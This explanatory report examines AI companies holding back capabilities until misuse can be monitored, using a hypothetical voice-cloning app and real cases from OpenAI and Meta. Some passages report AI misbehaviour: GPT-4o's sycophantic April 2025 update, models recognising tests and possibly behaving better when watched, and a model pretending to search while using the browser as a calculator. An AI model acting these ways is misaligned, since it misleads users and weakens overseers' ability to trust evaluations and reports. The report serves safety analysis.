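# Holding back an AI capability until its harms can be monitored

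## What does it mean to hold a capability back until it can be monitored?

Holding back an AI capability means keeping a finished product from users until the company can detect and stop the harm people do with it. This policy only makes sense if tests before launch miss some problems, because otherwise the company could fix everything first and would not need to monitor the product afterwards.

A hypothetical company runs an app for making audiobooks. Its engineers finish a feature that copies voices. A user uploads fifteen seconds of someone speaking and types a text, and the app reads the text in that person's voice. The feature works and could go live on Monday. The company holds it back and announces that it will launch the feature once it can trace any clip to the account that made it and close that account the same day.

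The company is the *deployer*, because it decides whether users get the feature and on what terms. It may have trained the voice model itself or licensed it. Voice copying is the *capability*. A capability can be anything a product lets users do, from one feature to everything a new model can do. *Deferral* means holding back something that could launch now, with the stated intention of launching it later. The *release condition* is the announced requirement about tracing clips and closing accounts. *Monitoring* means observing the capability in use well enough to detect harm, trace its cause and act on it.

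The product is partly based on a real one. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI let a small group of partners try it but declined to release it widely. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that scammers have used AI voices to pose as relatives in distress. It also found that four of six voice-copying products lacked basic safeguards against unauthorized copying.

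### The four jobs of monitoring

Suppose a fraudster takes a student's voice from an online video, clones it in the audiobook app, and phones her grandmother to ask for bail money. Monitoring can help here only if the deployer completes four tasks in order.

1. Record use: the app stores who uploaded which sample, what text they typed, what audio came out, and when.
2. Detect harm: a classifier (a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags likely misuse) picks out the plea for money, or the grandmother's bank reports the call.
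3. Trace the harm to a cause: staff match the call to a clip, the clip to an account, and the account to whatever gap let it through.
4. Act: they close the account, repair the gap, or withdraw the feature.

Without records, the company has nothing to compare with a recording that the police bring in. Logging has to be ready on the day of launch, because earlier use can't be logged afterward. Without detection, the evidence sits unexamined among millions of harmless audiobook chapters. Without tracing, the company knows that someone is using copied voices to steal but can't tell which customer it is, or even whether the clip came from its own app. It can then only ignore the problem or switch the feature off for everybody. A company that has records, detection and tracing may still be unable to act, because nobody is on duty at the weekend or because its contract with a business customer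 doesn't allow it to cut off service.

The jobs form a chain that works only if every job succeeds. If each one succeeds nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about two times in three.

A company's tool for detecting its own AI-generated audio appears to have failed in a real case. In January 2024, an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that Pindrop, a firm that detects voice fraud, concluded the audio almost certainly came from the software of ElevenLabs, a voice-copying company. ElevenLabs offers a public classifier meant to recognize its own audio. The classifier gave the phone recording a likelihood of 2 percent, but reported an 84 percent match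 for a version that Pindrop had cleaned. The audio was still traced to an account, which ElevenLabs suspended, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Tracing and action partly worked, but only after outsiders had detected the misuse, and by then the calls had gone out. Identifying an account also doesn't establish who was responsible. New Hampshire's attorney general named the Texas telemarketing company behind the call about two weeks later, the radio station WYSU (2024) reported.

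This way of dividing the work comes from computer security. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted the routine that security teams follow after a break-in and proposed four stages for AI developers: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. By "deployment corrections" they mean restrictions on a model that is already in use. They want developers to write the right to impose these restrictions into customer contracts, a right that was missing in the example of the business customer. They also separate containment, such as closing the fraudster's account, from remediation, such as changing the feature so that the same trick fails next time. Neither returns the grandmother's money, and being unable to undo the harm matters a great deal when the harm is much worse than fraud.

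In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring more narrowly, as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. A deployer could meet that definition without being able to stop any harm it finds. The definition would therefore be too weak as a release condition, which is why this report counts acting on what is measured as one of the jobs of monitoring. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues also describe best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring as still nascent.

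### Monitoring and blocking

Blocking stops a harm from happening, while monitoring detects it. If the audiobook app refuses to copy the voice of any head of state, it can't produce the fake presidential message, so there is nothing to detect. But the company has to know in advance what to refuse. A list of famous voices won't include the student's, so her grandmother is protected only if someone notices the misuse.

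Companies tend to announce prevention and monitoring together under the word "safeguards", meaning any measure that prevents or limits harm. OpenAI's account of Voice Engine lists a watermark for tracing audio, "proactive monitoring" of use, and a proposed "no-go voice list" in a single paragraph on safety. There are decent reasons to group them, since both can use the same tools. A classifier can block a request or only flag it, depending on how the deployer sets it up, and O'Brien and colleagues describe output filtering as both monitoring for dangerous outputs and filtering them out. Blocked requests also show the company which users to watch, since someone who is refused a senator's voice may well try a mayor's next. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* puts prevention and detection under separate headings, yet the company also watches for users who try to generate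 a blocked voice and takes action against them.

Because "safeguards" can mean either prevention or monitoring, a promise to launch "once safeguards are in place" doesn't specify which kind. A deployer could keep that promise with a blocklist alone and launch without knowing what people do with everything the list lets through. For Voice Engine, OpenAI wanted any broad deployment to include a check that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice, as well as the no-go list. Both measures mainly prevent misuse. OpenAI listed monitoring among the measures already in place for the small preview, but didn't state what it would have to achieve with millions of users.

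### What deferral is not

Permanently refusing to release a capability is a different decision from deferring it, although the two can look the same from outside for years. Microsoft came close to refusal with VALL-E 2, a voice imitator. Its developers considered it too dangerous for public release, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024). A refusal needs no release condition, but a deferral without one is hard to tell from a refusal. A fair test is whether an outsider could tell what would end the wait. Companies sometimes leave the matter open on purpose. In 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote that it would decide "whether and how" to deploy Voice Engine at scale.

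Pausing training stops a company from creating a capability or making it stronger, while deferral only delays its release to customers. The audiobook company can keep improving its voice model while customers wait, and its own staff can use it. Deferral therefore does little about dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of the model. A training pause would be an odd answer to the voice problem, which comes from a lack of monitoring rather than a flaw in the model.

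Companies also cancel products because the model itself behaves badly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as early shutdowns. In both cases, anyone who read the output could see the problem, and the remedy was a better model. With voice cloning, the model can work as intended while the deployer doesn't know how people are using it. A clip sounds the same whether or not the speaker agreed to it, and a better model makes fraud easier.

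### What a deployer can hold back

Deferral is rarely all or nothing. The voice business alone supplies examples of most of the places where a deployer can draw the line.

- A single feature. From September 2023 Voice Engine powered the spoken voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the company launched it for that use only, because of the new risks. The model was live while the copying of new voices stayed back.
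- A group of users. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide, as of August 2026, restricts custom voices to eligible customers and requires a recording in which the speaker consents. Giving a capability only to vetted users goes by the name of trusted access.
- A kind of input or output. By September 2026 any customer of OpenAI's programming interface could create a voice from a written description, but a voice made from a recording still required the consent recording. On the output side, a deployer can withhold particular voices.
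- Access for other companies' software. xAI lets users create up to 30 custom voices by hand in its console and reserves creation through its programming interface for teams on an enterprise plan. It gives no safety reason. The line still matters for monitoring, since a program can request copies far faster than a person can, and the people using that program are somebody else's customers.
- A whole model, as when OpenAI postponed its first open model in years in July 2025.

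O'Brien and colleagues list similar restrictions that a deployer can impose after launch, and add limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour. Because the restrictions are largely the same before and after launch, a deployer that has built them to defer a capability can reuse them in an emergency. A staged rollout also uses them, starting with a small group of users and gradually enlarging it. But the more specific a restriction is, the more the deployer must know about its users to enforce it. When another firm builds an app on top of the voice model, the deployer sees the firm's account and may never learn who typed the text.

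### Why publishing the weights ends the choice

Almost everything so far assumes that the model stays on servers the deployer controls. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard formulation of this assumption. An AI model is both a tool that people can use and a file that people can copy, and a company can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls the rules on who may use the tool, and for what, *use controls*. These rules hold only as long as *modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the system or building their own version without the rules.

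The file contains the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. Shevlane argues that this is irreversible because the giver can't take shared information back and the recipients can pass it on. Publishing only part of a model doesn't work well either. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but users could find substitutes for that code online. Shevlane thinks there is no "sweet spot" where people know enough to do the good things but not the harmful ones.

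If the audiobook company published its voice model, it could no longer do any of the four jobs. It would receive no log of the fraudster's session and would have no account to trace or close. Shipping a classifier with the model would not help, because users can trivially disable such external tools, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. The developer of an open model also cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix, whereas the host of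 a closed model can roll one out to everyone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that tie altered copies to the original, and signals from abuse of similar hosted systems, but says such indirect signals do not close the gap in monitoring. These methods can help with detection and can sometimes trace a clip to a model, but they don't identify the person who ran it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could watch for harmful use of open models, since large deployments mostly run on rented clusters. That might work for the largest models, but it would miss a small voice model running on a home computer.

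Published weights are therefore very unlikely ever to meet the release condition "until we can monitor it". Before publication, the deployer has to decide whether the model would be acceptable with almost no monitoring. OpenAI treated its open model roughly in this way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay in July 2025 and said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff played the attacker and retrained the model for biological, chemical and cyber harm. They concluded that the retrained version still fell short of the company's "High" capability level, and that existing open models already came close to it on most of the biological evaluations. OpenAI released the open model on August 5.

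Three weeks later Microsoft did the reverse, releasing a model before restricting it. It published VibeVoice, a speech model, on August 25, discovered unintended uses, and had removed the text-to-speech code by September 5, according to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In a surviving copy of the notice, Microsoft says it disabled the project "until we are confident", which is worded like a release condition. The project page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

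Publishing a model's weights can still be reasonable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open weights for the most capable systems, but grants that they allow private local use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. A clinic that restores patients' voices might reasonably prefer a model it can run without sending recordings to anyone. Shevlane addresses the complaint that hosted access concentrates power in the developer, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. For a deployer that wants to publish, Casper and colleagues recommend giving partial access first and watching for unexpected uses, while the deployer can still change its safeguards or decide not to publish.

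## Which harms do tests before launch miss?

Tests before launch tend to miss harms that are too rare to turn up in a small sample, that an attacker spreads over many requests or accounts, that come from people who change their methods when they meet a defence, or that take months to develop. The audiobook company could test its voice feature carefully for weeks and see none of these.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

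Suppose testers hold n conversations with a model and none turns out harmful. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each conversation has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask how large p can get before a clean run becomes less likely than 1 in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

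p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in a 1995 paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

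Even if 10,000 test conversations turn up no harm, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a product that handles a billion conversations a week, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful conversations a week. To lower that limit to one a week, testers would need three billion conversations with no harm, equal to three weeks of the product's entire traffic.

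The 300,000 is an upper bound, and the real number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when used in later decisions. A deployer that treated the upper bound as the expected harm would hold back nearly every capability.

The ceiling can also be too low. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists what the rule requires: independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. AI tests fit none of these conditions well. If the 10,000 conversations are rewordings of fifty prompts, and rewording doesn't change the result, the testers have in effect run fifty tests and the ceiling is 6 percent. Someone also has to sort the conversations into harmful and harmless, and a grader that recognizes only half the harmful ones doubles the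 ceiling to 6/n.

Above all, test conversations have to resemble real use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a model. Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests as tests, and 5.4 percent of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind don't help.

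The same request may draw a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once, so a clean test result can hide a risky request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a dangerous response to each request, then extend the trend among the ten riskiest to a much larger number of requests. Going from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of their misuse forecasts. The method helps testers learn more from a small sample, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the test requests must still be drawn from the same mix as the real ones.

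### Attackers who divide the work or change their methods

A fraudster could have a cloned voice say "Grandma, it's me" in one request and read out bank details in another, and neither clip would look like fraud. *Magnet* (2026) argues more generally that checks on single conversations fail when someone assembles a harmful result from harmless-looking pieces over many sessions.

The pieces can also come from many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its chatbot, Claude, and train their own models on them. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each. Training one model on another's answers is common and often legitimate, and the victim here was Anthropic rather than the public, but a fraud ring could spread its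 requests in the same way. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, the requests differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and Anthropic traced them partly through internet addresses. Before launch, testers have no accounts to link and no normal use to compare requests with.

Attackers also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the laboratory MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to HEAL Security. MiniMax was reacting to a launch rather than a defence, but a fraudster who faces a new filter has the same reason to hurry. Testers can try only the attacks they know at the time. If someone later finds a phrasing that gets past the filter and posts it online, the rate of harm can jump from almost nothing to thousands of cases in an afternoon. The rule of three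 can't account for this because it assumes a constant probability. Jones and colleagues also limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt.

### Harms that build up slowly

A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it, and see friends less, without any single conversation looking harmful. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start was not directly linked to lower well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through people who kept using the app heavily, and it went along with spending less time with others in person. The effects were small, most participants dropped out before the second survey, and lonely people may use companions more to begin with. Even so, a test that measured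 people only at the start could not have found this pattern.

Shorter studies can find different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A randomized trial is better evidence about cause than a survey, so the harm may be absent on average, but it may also take longer than three weeks to appear. A company that launched based on such a trial would have no evidence about effects at twelve months. Even a four-week study of emotional dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), involved 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages, which is a lot to require before every update.

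Signs of dependence on ChatGPT appeared in public after launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the product. Posts about emotional attachment, and about using ChatGPT for therapy, began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers' monitoring method, which they applied retrospectively, would have raised an alarm in October 2024. Reddit users aren't typical and they choose what to post, so this doesn't measure how common attachment was. A year later, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's own figures, in which 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week, or 1.2 million of 800 million users.

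Asking users whether they are happy may not reveal that an assistant is distorting their beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of these harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average.

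### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on that sort of approval when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company missed this before launch.

OpenAI's update did well on the company's fixed tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance. Some expert testers said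 the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

User ratings were probably part of the cause. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal used in training, and OpenAI thinks this favoured agreeable answers. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to check the result, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

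OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to soften the behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports outside OpenAI of the model praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

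A sycophancy test before launch might well have caught this, and OpenAI said afterward that it was adding one. The testers' doubts were also available before launch. But however many tests a model passes, the results can't put an upper limit on a harm that nobody is measuring. The rollback was also quick partly by luck, because flattery this crude is easy to spot and to joke about online. Users' growing attachment to the same model had attracted much less attention over the previous year.

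### Why waiting may not produce good monitoring

Companies learn what to monitor by looking at real use. OpenAI, for example, has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. Those conversations are about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behaviour. This method can't be used on a capability that has been held back, because it needs conversations with actual users.

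This creates a circular problem, because the deployer won't launch until it can monitor but has to launch to learn to monitor well. Of the four jobs of monitoring, detection is the most affected. Before launch, the audiobook company can build its logs, rehearse tracing a clip to an account, and put someone on duty at the weekend. Its fraud classifier is harder to prepare, because it has to recognize how real fraudsters phrase their requests without flagging a thriller writer whose kidnapped heroine begs for ransom money. If the release condition requires a classifier that has been shown to work on real traffic, the company can't meet it just by waiting.

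The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. When everyone could see the pollution, too many other things already depended on the car.

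Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to predict, and becomes hard to change once it is widely used. Holding back a capability keeps a company at the early stage. GPT-4o illustrates how change becomes harder later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to the model in about 24 hours. When it replaced GPT-4o itself that August, after more than a year of use, many people objected to losing what they called a companion. The backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore the model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Dai and colleagues counted complaints about GPT-4o's successor in the week after the switch and found that emotional engagement figured in at least 30.5 percent of them.

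Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. For a capability on the deployer's own servers, this favors launching with good monitoring and a working off switch over waiting for certainty. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody knows how much to spend. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't have priced the equipment to monitor it either. The objection has force, because a voice company can't budget for a harm it hasn't thought of the way it can for fraud, which it already knows about.

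### What a company can learn without launching

In red-teaming, testers play the attackers. They can prove that a harm is possible, but they can't show how many people will attempt it, and other attackers may succeed where they failed. Companies can also use the testers' attacks to train a classifier before any real ones occur. Other tests simulate ordinary customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes before it changes a service agent. The simulations caught failed calls to the bank's tools and a faulty configuration. But they use stand-ins for any tools that could change a customer's account, so they can't show what the agent would do to a real account.

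Replaying old traffic gets closer to real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Graders counted the bad answers. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 92 percent of the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, against 54 percent for the company's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that changed by that much, including deceptive behaviour that those prompts don't cover, replay was right in 84 percent of cases. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One forecast, of how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers blame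 most of that error on differences between the replay setup and the real product.

Replay also misses rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate it can detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a week, a harm just below that rate could still occur nearly 5,000 times a week. Because the new model writes only one answer per conversation, replay also can't reveal a dependence that grows over months.

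A worse problem for a deferred capability is that the old traffic comes from people who didn't have it. The audiobook company's logs record what customers had its stock voices read aloud, but not whose voices they would copy. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. Replay therefore works best for a new version of an existing product, where the circle was already weakest.

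Staff can use the capability for real work before customers get it. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Such use reveals bugs and odd behaviour in long tasks that scripted tests rarely reach. If a thousand employees held twenty conversations a day for thirty days without a harmful one, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations at 1 in 200,000. But that limit applies only to employees, who know their employer can read the logs and are unlikely to clone a stranger's voice to defraud her family.

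How much a company can learn in these ways depends on how new the capability is. Croy argues against Collingridge that people could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of any car in 1908. Voice copying is now more like the electric car. The fake Biden call and the calls from "relatives" in distress have already happened, so the audiobook company can study them before launch. The first company to offer a capability has no such cases, and may have to let at least a small group of users try it to get any.

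## What happened when AI companies held back single features?

In six public cases between 2022 and 2026, five at OpenAI and one at Meta, companies that held back a feature mostly waited for better blocking or a more finished product. Monitoring was part of the stated reason in two of the cases, and in both the company didn't say in advance how good the monitoring had to be.

### Face editing in DALL-E 2

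OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a model that makes and edits images from written descriptions, in April 2022. An early version let people upload and edit a photograph of a person, but OpenAI removed the function over safety concerns, according to The Decoder. DALL-E 2 then rejected both uploads with realistic faces and attempts to imitate celebrities or politicians. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) explains that the worry was deepfakes, which are fake images that seem to show someone doing something they never did.

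OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a release condition during the wait. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes the email OpenAI sent users in September 2022 to explain the release. The email credited stronger filters against sexual, political and violent images, work on reducing false alarms, and "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse". The filters are a form of blocking, while detection and response are two of the four jobs of monitoring. OpenAI gave no error rates, so outsiders had to take all of this on trust. When a company reveals a condition only after meeting it, outsiders also have no chance to see the company fall short.

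OpenAI held back faces for five months at most. By its account, experience with the rest of the product made it possible to release them. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits real-world use with improving the company's safety systems, and reports that by that September more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. A company needs users in order to learn how to monitor them, and OpenAI partly avoided this problem by holding back only faces, which let it watch how people tried to misuse everything else.

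No widely reported deepfake scandal seems to have followed. That is weak evidence that the new safeguards worked, because anyone who wanted to make a fake nude of a classmate had little reason to choose the stricter product. The rival image generator Stable Diffusion had next to no safety filters, as PetaPixel noted at the time.

### Image input for GPT-4

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could already read pictures, but customers could only send it text. Search Engine Journal lists some of the risks of letting it read pictures: unreliable medical advice, solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and images that hide jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety rules.

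OpenAI said it would start with one partner, Be My Eyes, to prepare image input for "wider availability", but this goal didn't specify what would count as failure. Be My Eyes builds tools for people with impaired vision. From March to early August 2023, it tested an assistant that describes photographs with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023). The pilot was partly about quality, since a model that misreads a medicine label does more damage when the user can't see the label.

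OpenAI announced the broad release of GPT-4's image input on September 25, 2023, a little over six months after the release of GPT-4 itself. Outside developers did not get access until November 6, according to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*.

Better refusals made the release possible, and OpenAI did publish numbers for them. Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* summarizes the results: the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit instructions and every request for an inference that the picture couldn't support. OpenAI also extracted any text from uploaded images and scored it for moderation, so that people couldn't photograph a forbidden question instead of typing it. These measures all block requests, and OpenAI planned monitoring only for after the release, when it would improve refusals by learning from real use.

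Outsiders could check more in this case than in the other five, but still not much. OpenAI chose the test questions, ran the test and published the result at launch. It had not announced a target in March, so outsiders can't tell whether the 97.2 percent score met a standard set in advance. No serious harm from image input seems to have become widely known since.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, was showing a prototype to senior policymakers by the summer of 2023, and previewed the model publicly in March 2024 without launching it.

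OpenAI's stated condition was that it would hold conversations about responsible use, run small tests, and then decide, according to the passage that FlowingData (2024) quotes. Jeff Harris of OpenAI's product staff told TechCrunch that the company wanted "to make sure that everyone feels good about how it's being deployed", but no outsider could check whether everyone did. Maginative's *OpenAI Previews Voice Engine, And Shares Perspective on Synthetic Voice Technology* lists changes in society that OpenAI also called for. For example, banks and others should stop accepting a voice as proof of identity for sensitive information, and the public should learn what AI can do. Anyone could check whether a bank still accepts voices, but OpenAI never promised to wait until banks had stopped.

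OpenAI has not announced a general launch of Voice Engine under that name. Its closest offering is custom voices, which were open to eligible customers in August 2026, 29 months after the preview, and may or may not run on the same model. Voice copying at OpenAI is therefore currently limited to trusted access. Customers must supply a consent recording, which closely matches a safeguard the company asked for in 2024. This is one of the few cases where an announced requirement visibly appeared in the product.

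The harm that people feared continued through other companies' tools. GZERO Media published the objection that OpenAI didn't need a limited preview to understand the risks, because fake Biden calls and criminals imitating people's children had already made them clear. The objection seems right that the fraud already existed, but a small test can still show whether a consent check stops fraudsters and how many honest customers it turns away, which news reports about fraud don't make obvious.

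### ChatGPT's advanced voice mode

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT that answered fast enough for ordinary conversation. The company planned to start testing it with a small group of paying subscribers in late June, but on June 25 it postponed the test by a month.

The company said it needed the time "to reach our bar to launch", according to a statement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024). It had to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its servers for millions of simultaneous users. The Decoder reported that the full release was planned for the fall, but that the timing would depend on meeting safety and reliability standards.

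OpenAI didn't publish its bar for launch, so outsiders couldn't check whether the feature met it. They also couldn't tell which of the three reasons was delaying the launch. The announcement could have read the same if the model's refusals had already been good enough and the servers had been the only problem.

OpenAI began the small test at the end of July and started giving the mode to Plus subscribers in general in late September, both roughly when it had said it would. This suggests an ordinary engineering delay more than a release condition, because a team can usually forecast when it will finish a known list of work more easily than when it will solve a safety problem. OpenAI relied only on its own judgment in deciding to release the mode.

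The voice mode doesn't seem to have caused a major scandal by speaking forbidden content after it opened. Emotional attachment to the underlying model, GPT-4o, did become a public problem, but it wasn't among the three reasons for the delay. Reddit posts about attachment were already rising before the voice mode opened, so the voice can't have started the trend.

### Deep research for outside developers

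OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes deep research as a version of OpenAI's models that searches the internet in many steps and works through what it finds. In February 2025, paying users could run it inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept it out of its API, the programming interface for other companies' software.

The system card originally gave the risk of persuasion as the reason for keeping deep research out of the API. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* preserves the wording, which said OpenAI was deploying the model only in ChatGPT "while we work to reconsider our approach to persuasion". The fear was that software could spread false information on a large scale or tailor a misleading message to each reader. OpenAI conceded that this model was slow and expensive, and therefore a poor tool for mass misinformation.

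OpenAI then removed the condition. TechCrunch, which had reported the decision, added an update in which OpenAI said that its paper was "incorrectly worded" and that the persuasion research was separate from the decision about the API. OpenAI rewrote the passage to match. The reason for the deferral is therefore unknown. The first version may have been a drafting error, as OpenAI said, or the company may not have wanted to commit to solving persuasion before it could sell the product. OpenAI's rules at the time didn't require it to wait, because it had rated the model's persuasion risk "medium" and its framework allowed the release of anything rated medium or lower.

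Four months later, in late June 2025, OpenAI released deep research models to developers through the API. It doesn't appear to have tied the date to any finding about persuasion. No persuasion campaign that used the models has come to light, but one would be hard to find because a misleading article doesn't show which model did the research for it.

### Meta's AI characters and teenagers

Meta's AI characters are chatbots with invented personalities, many of them made by users. Meta temporarily pulled teens' access to these characters after harm had already occurred. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) recounts that Reuters had reported on an internal Meta document permitting "sensual" conversations with minors, and that Meta later called this language erroneous. In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), a group that reviews media for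 families, tested Meta's AI and found that it readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

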